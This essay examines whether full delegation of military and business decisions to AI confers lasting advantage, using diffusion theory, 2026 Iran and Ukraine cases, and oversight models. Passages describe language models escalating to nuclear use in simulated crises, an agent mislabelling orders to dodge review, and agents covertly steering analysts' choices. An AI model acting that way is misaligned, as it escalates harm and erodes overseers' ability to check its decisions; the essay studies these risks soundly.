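Political scientists disagree about what stops rivals from catching up. Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that a state needs enough money to adopt an innovation and an organisation that can change to use it. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required little reorganisation, so rich states had the advantage in adopting them. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book quotes his finding that most countries have preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

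Horowitz also applies the theory to suicide bombing, which cost little but required a group to make large changes in how it recruited and operated. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while older groups such as the Provisional IRA didn't. His critics in H-Diplo/ISSF argue that a terrorist group's size would be a better measure of its flexibility than its age, which he uses. Without a reliable measure, it is too easy to use the theory to explain any outcome after the event.

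For an organisation that already has good AI, handing it all decisions is likewise cheap but hard to organise. If Horowitz is right, young organisations with few established managers or officers will do this first. They can gain a lot, but they are the least likely to have the factories, money and allies that turned other early leads into lasting power.

In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle argues that the outcome of land battles since 1918 has depended mainly on force employment, or how an army uses its troops and weapons, rather than on the weapons themselves. Troops can survive very powerful weapons if they spread out, hide, support each other with fire and keep reserves behind the front. If they fail to do this, they suffer terrible losses, which get worse as the weapons used against them improve.

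His evidence includes battles that technology alone doesn't easily explain. In March 1918 Germany broke through the British lines on the Western Front, where defensive weapons were supposed to make a breakthrough nearly impossible. In July 1944 Britain attacked in Normandy with far more tanks and aircraft than Germany, and a German defence in depth stopped it. In 1991 the American-led coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, but many Iraqi units had hidden their tanks behind loose piles of sand, which revealed the tanks' positions and didn't stop shells. A better-trained army might have inflicted far heavier losses on the coalition.

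Biddle's theory can predict an advantage for either side. A restrained rival with skilled troops could offset much of the lone delegator's gain from speed by giving the delegator's AI few targets to find. But force employment consists of decisions about where to move, when to fire and what to hold back, and a fully delegated army would leave those decisions to AI. If the AI makes them better than officers do, the theory predicts a large advantage for the delegator.

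Gilli and Gilli disagree with Horowitz's view that specific technologies are fairly easy to copy. They argue that Germany could copy the Dreadnought quickly because engineers of that time could understand a ship by looking at it or reading its plans. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Engineers now learn much of how to build one by experience and can't fully write it down. That knowledge is also spread among thousands of them, so a spy or a defector can supply only a small part.

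Their main example is China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth aircraft, and China obtained the wreck of another stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia. It also spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. Yet in 2019, more than 20 years after the programme began, Gilli and Gilli judged that China's J-20 still had worse engines than the F-22 and was easier to detect. China has since built several hundred J-20s, so the gap may have been smaller than they thought, or temporary. Even so, the J-20 entered service 12 years after the F-22, a much longer lag than Germany's in matching the Dreadnought.

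The United States had trouble reproducing a material for its own nuclear warheads. It took ten years and more than $90 million, because few records existed and almost all of the people who knew how to make the material had left.

Jeffrey Ding considers the whole economy, not just armed forces. According to Wellisz's summary in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), Ding's main claim in his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, is that nations rise by spreading general-purpose technologies such as electricity across many industries, rather than by dominating a few leading ones. A country that invents the best AI could therefore lose to one that uses slightly worse AI more widely.

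Ding and Dafoe apply this idea to war by comparing Britain and Russia. Before 1914 the Russian army trained scientists and bought more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country, but it had few skilled electricians to draw on and depended on imported parts. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned its marching orders by listening to its radio messages, and captured about 100,000 men. Russia's submarines were much closer to Britain's in quality, so Ding and Dafoe argue that Russia's problem was a weak electrical industry rather than general backwardness. The test is clever, but a comparison of only two countries can't rule out many other explanations.

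Horowitz and Ding also make different predictions about AI. Ding and Dafoe quote Horowitz's suggestion, which he offers as only one scenario, that commercial AI could spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe instead expect AI to favour countries whose civilian economies already use it widely, since buying one system is very different from changing a whole army. If they are right, an actor that alone hands all its decisions to AI, in a country with little AI industry, could end up like Russia, excellent at a few applications but unable to maintain the rest in a war.

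### The failures that nobody remembers

Lists of military revolutions exaggerate the advantage of adopting weapons early, because a new weapon becomes famous when somebody wins with it. France had the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, when it went to war with Prussia in 1870, but used it like ordinary artillery and lost. Russia pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in 1904 but lost its war with Japan. Germany had the first ballistic missiles and some of the first jet fighters in 1944 but surrendered in 1945.

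Suppose 100 armies adopt a new way of fighting before their rivals do, and 20 of them win a major victory as a result. If history books cover 90% of those victories and 10% of the other cases, they will describe 26 early adopters, 18 of whom won. The success rate will then appear to be 69% when it was actually 20%.

Studies of military innovation also miss slow, widespread changes. Ding and Dafoe cite a review of 60 cases, drawn from 73 books and articles, that doesn't include electricity. Electricity improved radios, searchlights, fire control for guns, and factories over many decades, but it isn't associated with any famous battle.

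The evidence may also be biased in the other direction, because the best-known cases are rivalries between great powers that lasted long enough for both sides to adapt. A duchy that lost its castles to cannon in 1450 disappeared as a competitor, so it is unlikely to appear in books about how great powers respond to innovation. Cases of decisive advantage could therefore be missing because the loser didn't survive long enough to catch up.

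### Whether AI breaks the pattern

Gilli and Gilli's account of tacit knowledge may not apply to AI. Engineers can't write down everything they know about jet engines, but a thief can use a copy of a model's weights without understanding them, so rivals could catch up in days. They would still need sensors, secure communications and weapons that work with the model, which would be no easier to build. The F-35 fighter's 5.6 million lines of onboard code, for example, are useless without the rest of the aircraft.

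In 2019 Gilli and Gilli also judged that AI could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them. That judgment looks doubtful now that AI agents have designed whole series of experiments on their own. If AI can rediscover what thousands of engineers learned by trial and error, complex weapons may become easier to copy again.

AI could also speed up reorganisation, which was slow enough to hold back earlier adopters. In his Pentagon assessment, Krepinevich proposed using computer simulations to try out new units before creating them, though he warned that people can rig simulations to get the answer they want. AI could run far more of these trials, and an army of AI agents wouldn't need years of retraining each time its methods changed. Officers would still have reason to resist, as the navy's captains did, because full delegation would remove their authority.

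Ding and Dafoe estimated that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its most important military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That now seems too slow for some organisations, given how quickly AI came to lead research work at Anthropic, a young software company whose staff build the technology. Armies may take longer because they have conscripts, old equipment and enemies who try to break whatever they introduce.

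Faster change would help followers as well as leaders. Germany needed about four years to copy the Dreadnought. If AI made such copying ten times as fast, a similar lead would last about five months. If technology also advanced ten times as fast, the leader would be just as far ahead in capability but would have only a tenth of the time to use its advantage.

Germany took well under five months to defeat France in 1940, but its armies stalled outside Moscow after about five and a half months of fighting the Soviet Union, short of fuel, winter clothing and men. Faster decisions would have done little to improve the roads and railways that supplied them. An AI-led army today would still have to move fuel, ammunition and soldiers or robots across a continent while its enemies' factories kept producing.

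The time limit matters much less if the leader can win through software. An AI that could break into a rival's command systems, power stations and weapons might disable them within hours, long before the rival could copy the leader, though it would have to reach nuclear forces too.

Rivals may also fail to respond when they have time. France saw how panzer divisions fought when Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, eight months before those divisions crossed the Meuse. The French army created some armoured divisions that winter, but kept most of its methods and its slow chain of command. A rival that requires humans to approve decisions could drop that rule in an afternoon, but it might take far longer to accept that the AI-run actor's early victories were due to more than luck.

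## What have AI-assisted wars shown so far?

No army is known to have handed all its decisions to AI. But the wars in Iran and Ukraine show what AI has already sped up in combat, and how much of the remaining delay comes from people.

### From detection to strike

Soldiers call the steps that lead to an attack the kill chain. For American air strikes in 2026, it looked roughly like this:

| Step | Who did it | Would full delegation shorten it? |
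|---|---|---|
| Find and identify a target | Software and analysts | Somewhat, since AI already does much of the work |
| Check the intelligence and the law | Analysts and military lawyers | Yes |
| Choose a weapon | Software suggested one and staff decided | A little |
| Approve the strike | A commander | Yes |
| Reach the target and hit it | Aircraft, ships and drones | No |
| Replace the weapons used | Factories and transport | Hardly |
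| Decide when to stop fighting | Political leaders | Only if the enemy stops too |

Palantir's Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps match them with weapons. The Carnegie Endowment study *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official's estimate that image-recognition software raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. People still approved the strikes, so a rival that keeps humans in charge can get all of this gain.

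How much more time full delegation would save depends on the rules for approval. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, but up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Suppose AI spots a missile launcher at once and a drone needs ten minutes to get into position and fire. An army that needs no approval hits the launcher after ten minutes. Its rival takes 15 minutes with a five-minute wait for approval (R = 1.5) and 70 minutes with an hour's wait (R = 7). If the launcher drives away after half an hour, it escapes only when approval takes an hour.

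Buildings don't move, so commanders can approve a strike on a naval base days before the aircraft take off. Full delegation to AI then saves no time on the day of the strike.

### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the American total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

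That is about 340 a day. If Maven could really process 5,000 a day, American forces struck about a fifteenth of what it could handle, so something else must have limited the pace, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth hitting. Approving strikes faster would have exhausted the target list sooner. O'Connor reports that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, had told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted it.

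Cooper says the United States met its military objectives in under 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz, and Khamenei's son led the country. Donald Trump and his vice president acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeat in the midterm elections. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory.

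The United States had a huge lead in targeting but didn't gain a decisive advantage over Iran, a much weaker state. An AI that also chose the strategy might have done better, but Maven wasn't used to work out what would make Iran give in.

Some of the clearest benefits came from tasks other than approving attacks. The head of the US Air Force's special operations command said AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

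### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156, including 120 children, in O'Connor's article to 182 in Iranian state media. The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016.

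The first detailed explanation came from *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which reported that the base was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed the changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Human reviewers would normally have rechecked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

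Three sources later told CNN that officials had ignored repeated alerts to check old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder reports that the military also missed a 2019 note in which an analyst had identified the site as a school. The note was in a system that wasn't connected to the one used for targeting.

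In September, news reports again linked AI to the Minab strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly listed reliance on Palantir's system among the causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

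These accounts are compatible. Maven could have recommended the site because it was on the old list, and a busy officer could have trusted the recommendation. But the Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, and it is still unclear whether Maven did more than repeat the old entry, who approved the target, how long they had to decide, and whether they looked at a recent image.

The available evidence suggests that a human signed off at Minab under time pressure. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, and American doctrine gives that decision to commanders. Minab therefore can't show how an army that delegated all its decisions to AI would behave. It does show that human approval gives little protection if the approver sees only what the database contains. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can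 authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September made a similar point.

The time pressure may also have been unnecessary. To spend one person-hour reviewing each of 1,000 targets within 24 hours, the military would have needed about 42 people on duty at a time, or 125 in total, each working one eight-hour shift. Some checks would have taken longer because they needed new satellite images, but the military could have done many checks before the war. ProPublica reports that it had instead dissolved its civilian-protection mission.

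One argument for delegation is that better automation might have saved the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and an AI could run that search for every target in minutes. But an AI that relied on the old database would have repeated the error wherever an entry was out of date. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

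### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is a better test of AI against an enemy that can respond. Pilots steer most of the small attack drones there by video. Jamming cuts the radio link, often in the last stretch before the target. Terminal guidance software then keeps the drone flying towards the target the pilot has already chosen.

Steckler cites a March 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, though their precision remains low. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. If the drone itself costs $500, each arrival costs an army about $3,300 without the module (at a 15% success rate) and about $1,070 with it (at 75%). The success rates come from an estimate rather than a controlled trial, and they count drones that reach their target whether or not they destroy it.

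This is a large gain from automation, but a person still selects the target and decides to attack. The pilot gives up the chance to call off the attack in the last few seconds, for instance because an ambulance has pulled up.

Fibre-optic drones keep the pilot in control through a long, thin cable, so there is no radio link to jam. Russia began to use them in large numbers in 2024, while Ukraine's leaders at first dismissed them as too crude. Ukraine then spent much of 2025 catching up. In 2026 a Ukrainian fibre-optic drone came first in the opening round of a Pentagon competition, scoring 99.3 out of 100. Russia had gained an early lead from a technology that kept humans fully in control, and Ukraine had matched it in roughly a year.

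Other advantages have faded in similar ways. Both armies have used the same Nvidia processors on their drones, although Russia has to smuggle them in. Both hide equipment under smoke and heat-masking covers or build decoys from plywood. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Ukraine has also cut its approval process for new unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, which gets good ideas to the front sooner but also lets Russia study them sooner. Neither side appears to have gained a lasting advantage from autonomy.

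Full autonomy would save Ukraine labour more than time. In late 2025, Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day. Each drone needed at least one pilot, and new pilots took about three months to become minimally effective. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 of them that year. If one person could safely supervise ten drones, the army could launch many more with the same staff. But in January 2026, the head of a Ukrainian company that makes autonomous drones said the state of swarming was "overstated". The small computers that fit on cheap drones also recognise objects about 30% less well than laboratory systems.

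### Dogfights between AI and pilots

AI has beaten people most clearly in air combat. In August 2020 the US military's research agency, DARPA, staged a simulated dogfight in which an AI from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulator gave the AI its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft's sensors can't always provide, and the AI made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training.

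In 2023, an AI flew a modified F-16 against a piloted one in actual flight, with safety pilots on board who never had to take over. DARPA didn't announce who won. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen fighter in exercises at ranges where pilots can't see each other and fight with missiles. By July 2026, the US Air Force had completed a live-fire test with the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted fighters.

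These trials suggest that an air force could gain from letting AI fly and fight. An AI can make turns that would knock a pilot unconscious, and a one-second delay can lose a dogfight. But a commander can approve the mission and the target before the fight begins, so a rival that keeps humans in charge could also let AI handle the manoeuvres.

The results probably won't carry over to fighting on the ground. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat among civilians. In 2009 he was commanding a platoon in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos takes this as a reason to keep people in charge and use AI to point out contradictions. The incident is at least as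 good a reason to doubt people, and his claim that AI can never acquire the necessary judgement is much stronger than his evidence.

### Why the American military is slow to adopt AI

Steckler, a former army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight groups: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Handing all battlefield decisions to AI directly removes only the human oversight obstacle.

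Developing and producing uncrewed systems can take years. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline. Many were Switchblade drones, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine. The Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, flew a year after its contract but needed six more years of development and testing before the Navy could use it. One manufacturer says that building drones in the United States costs 100 times as much because rules restrict Chinese parts.

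Troops also have to trust an AI system enough to use it. During fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because he wasn't sure about using it in combat. An order to delegate every decision to AI wouldn't have given him a reason to trust the update.

AI could shorten some of this work if it also ran procurement, planning and training, but battery factories would still have to be built. A military that wanted to delegate fully would therefore need years to prepare, and rivals would have some of that time to respond. Steckler thinks a major war would remove most of the obstacles, though possibly too late to matter. One exception is LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. A small company won the contract in summer 2025 and the drone was in combat within a year, though in this case the United States was catching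 up with Iran.

American policy already allows more delegation to AI. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot.

### When machines answer each other

Automated armed forces could trigger each other's attacks, much as trading programs triggered each other's sales in the 2010 flash crash. Suppose two countries' systems each answer an attack with 20% more force than they received. After ten replies, the attacks are about six times as large as the first. Political leaders have ten days to negotiate or order restraint if generals take a day over each reply, but only ten minutes if software takes a minute. If each reply instead uses 10% less force than the attack it answers, the fighting dies out at either speed.

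An actor that hands all its decisions to AI faces less risk of runaway escalation while its rival keeps humans in charge than after the rival copies it. If each side replies five times and the rival's generals take a day over each reply, the exchange lasts at least five days. Even then, the actor could start a war by mistake, and its AI could keep attacking without waiting for a reply.

Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* summarises a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who studied how military innovations spread. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American warships blockaded Cuba to stop Soviet weapons from reaching it. Horowitz imagined that these warships were autonomous and would automatically fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the line. If the Soviets knew this, they would have to either turn back or start a war, which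 might make the blockade a stronger deterrent. But the Americans would have to convince them that no human could intervene, and the Soviets might think it was a bluff. A technical fault could also cause the autonomous warships to sink a ship that hadn't crossed the line.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, on 25 October 1962, John F. Kennedy let a Soviet tanker, the Bucharest, through the blockade without a search to give the Soviet leader more time. An automated fleet programmed to fire on every ship that crossed the blockade would have sunk it. Programmers could make an exception for harmless tankers, but each exception makes the threat less automatic and gives the opponent something to exploit.

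Several researchers have used language models to simulate crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had one model control eight imaginary countries in each run. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models they tested, which are now badly out of date, tended to escalate, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 that hadn't received the usual safety training, and a sensible government would be unlikely to put that version in charge.

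In a 2025 benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, some models recommended much more escalation than others in the same scenarios. If a country used one model to run its forces, that model's tendency toward escalation or restraint would affect all of them at once.

Newer models aren't clearly more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public statement and an action, which didn't have to match. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type intended for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained unless the game had a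 deadline, which made it much more aggressive.

Payne's result is worrying but hard to translate into a probability of real war. He designed the games around nuclear crises, no real lives were at stake, and the models may have chosen moves that seemed to suit a strategy game. Human players sometimes use nuclear weapons in war games too. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), a study led by Max Lamparth, compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between America and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions, and a single action can matter a great deal in a crisis.

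Winning faster is worth little if it makes a catastrophe even slightly more likely. Suppose delegating decisions to AI raises a country's chance of winning a war from 50% to 60%, and a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad as an ordinary defeat. The gain disappears if delegation also adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, and a government couldn't learn it from experience the way a firm learns its error rate from bad orders. The rival would suffer in a nuclear war too, so the country that delegated might still end up stronger than its rival, but it would have very little left.

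## How much of the gain can be kept with humans at key decision points?

If B's manager approves every purchase while AI does the rest of the work 100 times faster than people did, A decides 10.9 times as fast as B. But most purchases don't need a manager, so B could keep its manager for the most consequential tenth of orders and let AI approve the others. Nine orders in ten would take 24 minutes, as they do at A, and the rest would take about four hours and 20 minutes. B's average would drop to 48 minutes, so A would be only about twice as fast.

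More generally, let f be the share of the old sign-off work that people keep. With h and s as before (the share of the original time that sign-off took, and how many times faster AI does everything else), the speed ratio becomes

R = fhs + (1 − fh)

For h = 0.1, the ratios are:

| Share of sign-off kept (f) | s = 20 | s = 100 | s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.9 | 10.9 | 100.9 |
| 30% | 1.6 | 4.0 | 31.0 |
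| 10% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

As AI speeds up, B has to review a smaller share of its orders to keep A's lead at twofold. B can review one order in ten at s = 100 but only one in a hundred at s = 1,000. Delays that neither firm can avoid shrink A's lead. If laboratory tests took up 5% of the original time, A would be only 1.2 times as fast as B at s = 100, with B still reviewing one order in ten.

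The manager's workload may also grow. At s = 100, B completes a purchase about 50 times as fast as it did before AI. If it also made 50 times as many purchases and the manager approved a tenth of them, the manager would have five times as many to approve as before. B would need five managers, or its one manager would have to spend a fifth as long on each purchase. A chip distributor is unlikely to find 50 times as many customers, but a laboratory could easily run 50 times as many experiments.

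B also stays slow on the decisions where speed may matter most. Buying spare chips after a factory fire is probably among the tenth of decisions that its humans review, so A still acts almost four hours earlier.

### Sorting decisions by stakes and reversibility

This assumes that B can tell in advance which decisions are important. If the reviewed tenth contains 90% of the potential losses, and the manager catches 80% of failures as before, B still prevents 72% of the losses. If B picked the tenth at random, it would prevent only 8%.

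The earlier break-even example shows how much a firm can gain by choosing well which decisions to review. Each decision earns 1 unit, 1% of decisions fail, and a failure costs 70 units on average. In the time that a firm with full review makes one decision and earns 0.9 units, A earns 3.3 and a firm with selective oversight earns 4.4. A does best if a failure costs less than about 58 units, selective oversight does best between about 58 and 340, and full review does best above that. But at a cost of 70, selective oversight would lose its lead over A if the tenth of decisions it reviews held only half of the potential losses.

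A simple rule for sorting is to ask for sign-off when

chance of failure × share of failures caught × loss from a failure > cost of the delay and the review

With a 1% chance of failure, an 80% catch rate and a cost of £100, the manager should see any order that could lose more than £12,500. That includes a £50,000 order for custom chips that nobody else would buy, but not one for standard chips that the supplier would take back for a 10% fee, because a mistake would then cost only £5,000. The supplier's deadline for returns also matters, since the order can't be reversed after that.

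The agent shouldn't decide which orders the manager reviews. A model that misreads a notice may also misjudge how important the resulting order is, and a misaligned one could label it routine to avoid review. B can instead use fixed rules, such as sending the manager every non-refundable order above a certain value. Rules like this miss losses that build up from small amounts, such as the 2% the supplier adds to 500 invoices, so B also needs limits on totals.

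AI companies already divide decisions roughly this way. People read a tiny share of what the agents do but make the largest decisions themselves. *rTaste* (2026) cites a METR assessment of four leading developers, which saw no sign that agents were choosing research priorities or dividing up budgets at any of the four. *rTaste* also tested whether a team of agents would propose better experiments than a single agent using the same model. On average, the team's proposals weren't measurably better, which suggests that a company can't get better research judgement just by running more copies.

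### Moving the decision instead of removing it

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approving every action of an agent on a long task "impossible by construction". A person can approve the plan instead. B's manager might approve once a week which parts to stock and which suppliers to use, and leave the individual orders to AI. But the agent might depart from the plan, or the plan might omit a choice that turns out to matter.

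Setting limits in advance works better for emergencies. B's manager could authorise the AI to spend up to £200,000 on any of 40 listed parts whenever a factory closes. After a fire, B would then buy those parts as quickly as A, up to that sum, even though a person had made the decision beforehand. But somebody has to foresee the fire and choose the parts, and the limit has to be set in software that the AI can't change.

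When an action can be undone, the AI can act first and a person can check afterwards. If a supplier lets B cancel within a day, B can order immediately and have its manager review the order that afternoon. This removes the delay and keeps nearly all the protection, as long as nobody acts on the order before the review. If a second agent has already rented a warehouse for the stock, cancelling the order no longer undoes the whole mistake.

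When a decision must wait for a person, AI can still shorten the wait by preparing the case. Much of B's four hours passes before the manager opens the request. An AI could put urgent requests first, attach the supplier's original notice and point out that the order equals six years of sales. If this cut the wait to one hour and B reviewed a tenth of the orders, B's average at s = 100 would be about 30 minutes, and A would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

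### Projects in which people set the direction

The clearest evidence of how people divide decisions with AI in practice comes from software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

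A typical session had about four rounds, and Claude took around ten actions per instruction. It took about 16 in sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where people made more than 80% of the execution decisions. So people who let Claude do the planning got more work between check-ins, but less than twice as much as in a typical session.

Users who knew the subject did much better. Sessions by users rated as novices at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19% of the time and the others 5–7%. The study compared people with other people, so it doesn't show that a human planner beats an AI planner. A model also rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions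 went well. Still, the results suggest that if humans keep the planning, they should know the work.

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on supervising stronger models, people kept only the choice of problem and the scoring rules. AI agents closed 97% of the performance gap in 800 combined hours, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week, or roughly 80 combined hours. The researchers gained more per hour, though the last part of the gap may be the hardest to close. The agents' advantage was that many of them could work at once, for about $22 an hour each in computing. The human role slowed the work very little, but it limited the value of the result. The agents' method scored well but didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and someone still had to find that out before the company relied on it.

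Direction from one person needn't slow a large project much either. Suppose a researcher directs a team of AI agents converting the 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. If the project takes ten days and the agents spend two of them waiting for the researcher, eliminating the waits would make it only 1.25 times as fast.

Mathematics suits selective oversight unusually well. A proof on paper makes the goal clear, and a proof checker verifies every line, so a person only needs to check that the formal statement means what it should. No comparable software can verify that B should buy 50,000 capacitors.

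Other work falls between the two. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. A falling error count is a good check on such work, though it wouldn't reveal a new fault elsewhere. Anthropic expects that if people keep setting directions and judging results while AI does the rest, a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. The forecast comes from a company that sells the AI, but it doesn't depend on full delegation.

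### When a person makes the decision worse

Human sign-off is worth the delay only if it improves decisions, and often it doesn't. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2024 meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together did significantly worse on average than whichever was better alone. The combination did better than either alone when AI was no better than people at the task, but worse than AI alone when AI was better. Working together also tended to improve results on tasks that involved creating something and worsen them on tasks that involved making a decision, which is what an approver does.

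As AI improves, human review can start to add more errors than it removes. For example, B's manager might stop 80% of the AI's bad orders but also reject 5% of its good ones. If the AI gets 900 of 1,000 orders right, the manager corrects 80 bad orders and rejects 45 good ones, for a net gain of 35 correct decisions. If the AI gets 990 right, the same manager corrects eight and rejects about 50, so B would make more correct decisions without him.

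Counting correct decisions can be misleading because some mistakes cost far more than others. Rejecting a good order may lose B £500, while approving the order for six years of obsolete parts may lose it £36,000 or more. If so, the eight corrections save at least £288,000 and the 50 wrong rejections cost £25,000. The meta-analysis is therefore a good reason to take people out of routine decisions, but a much weaker reason to take them out of decisions that could ruin the firm. It also compares human-AI teams with whichever of the two does better alone, so a team that does worse than AI alone may still do far better than people without AI.

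In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs knew which program to trust in which kind of position. Kasparov concluded in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

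Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. Top correspondence players, who may use computers and have days to think, now draw nearly all their games. Human help was most useful when the programs had weaknesses that people could recognise, as the Go program KataGo still does. People may stay useful for longer in business and war, where rules change and information is hidden, but the history of chess gives no reason to expect this to last indefinitely.

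### Whose judgement is it?

B's manager may also stop using his own judgement. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports the trial mentioned earlier, in which people chose the option their agent secretly favoured 86% of the time. The subjects were 50 analysts trained in working out causes from data. Each used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommended expanding or ending it. During the evaluation they made four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

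Chance alone would produce agreement half the time, so 86% agreement means the agent in effect settled about 72% of the choices. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched in 60% of cases. Afterwards, 77% of them repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

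The agent's influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. Yet the coin tosses behind the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This complicates selective oversight, because a manager who signs only the final recommendation may be approving a conclusion that the agent reached several steps earlier, through choices too small to send to anyone for review.

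Both options in the trial were reasonable, so it doesn't show that people approve bad decisions. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the analysts were new to farming and that the agent was told to take a side. It adds that an agent without such orders picked the same options in 91% of runs, so an ordinary agent also favors some options over others. Following AI may even have helped. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it, though the researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random.

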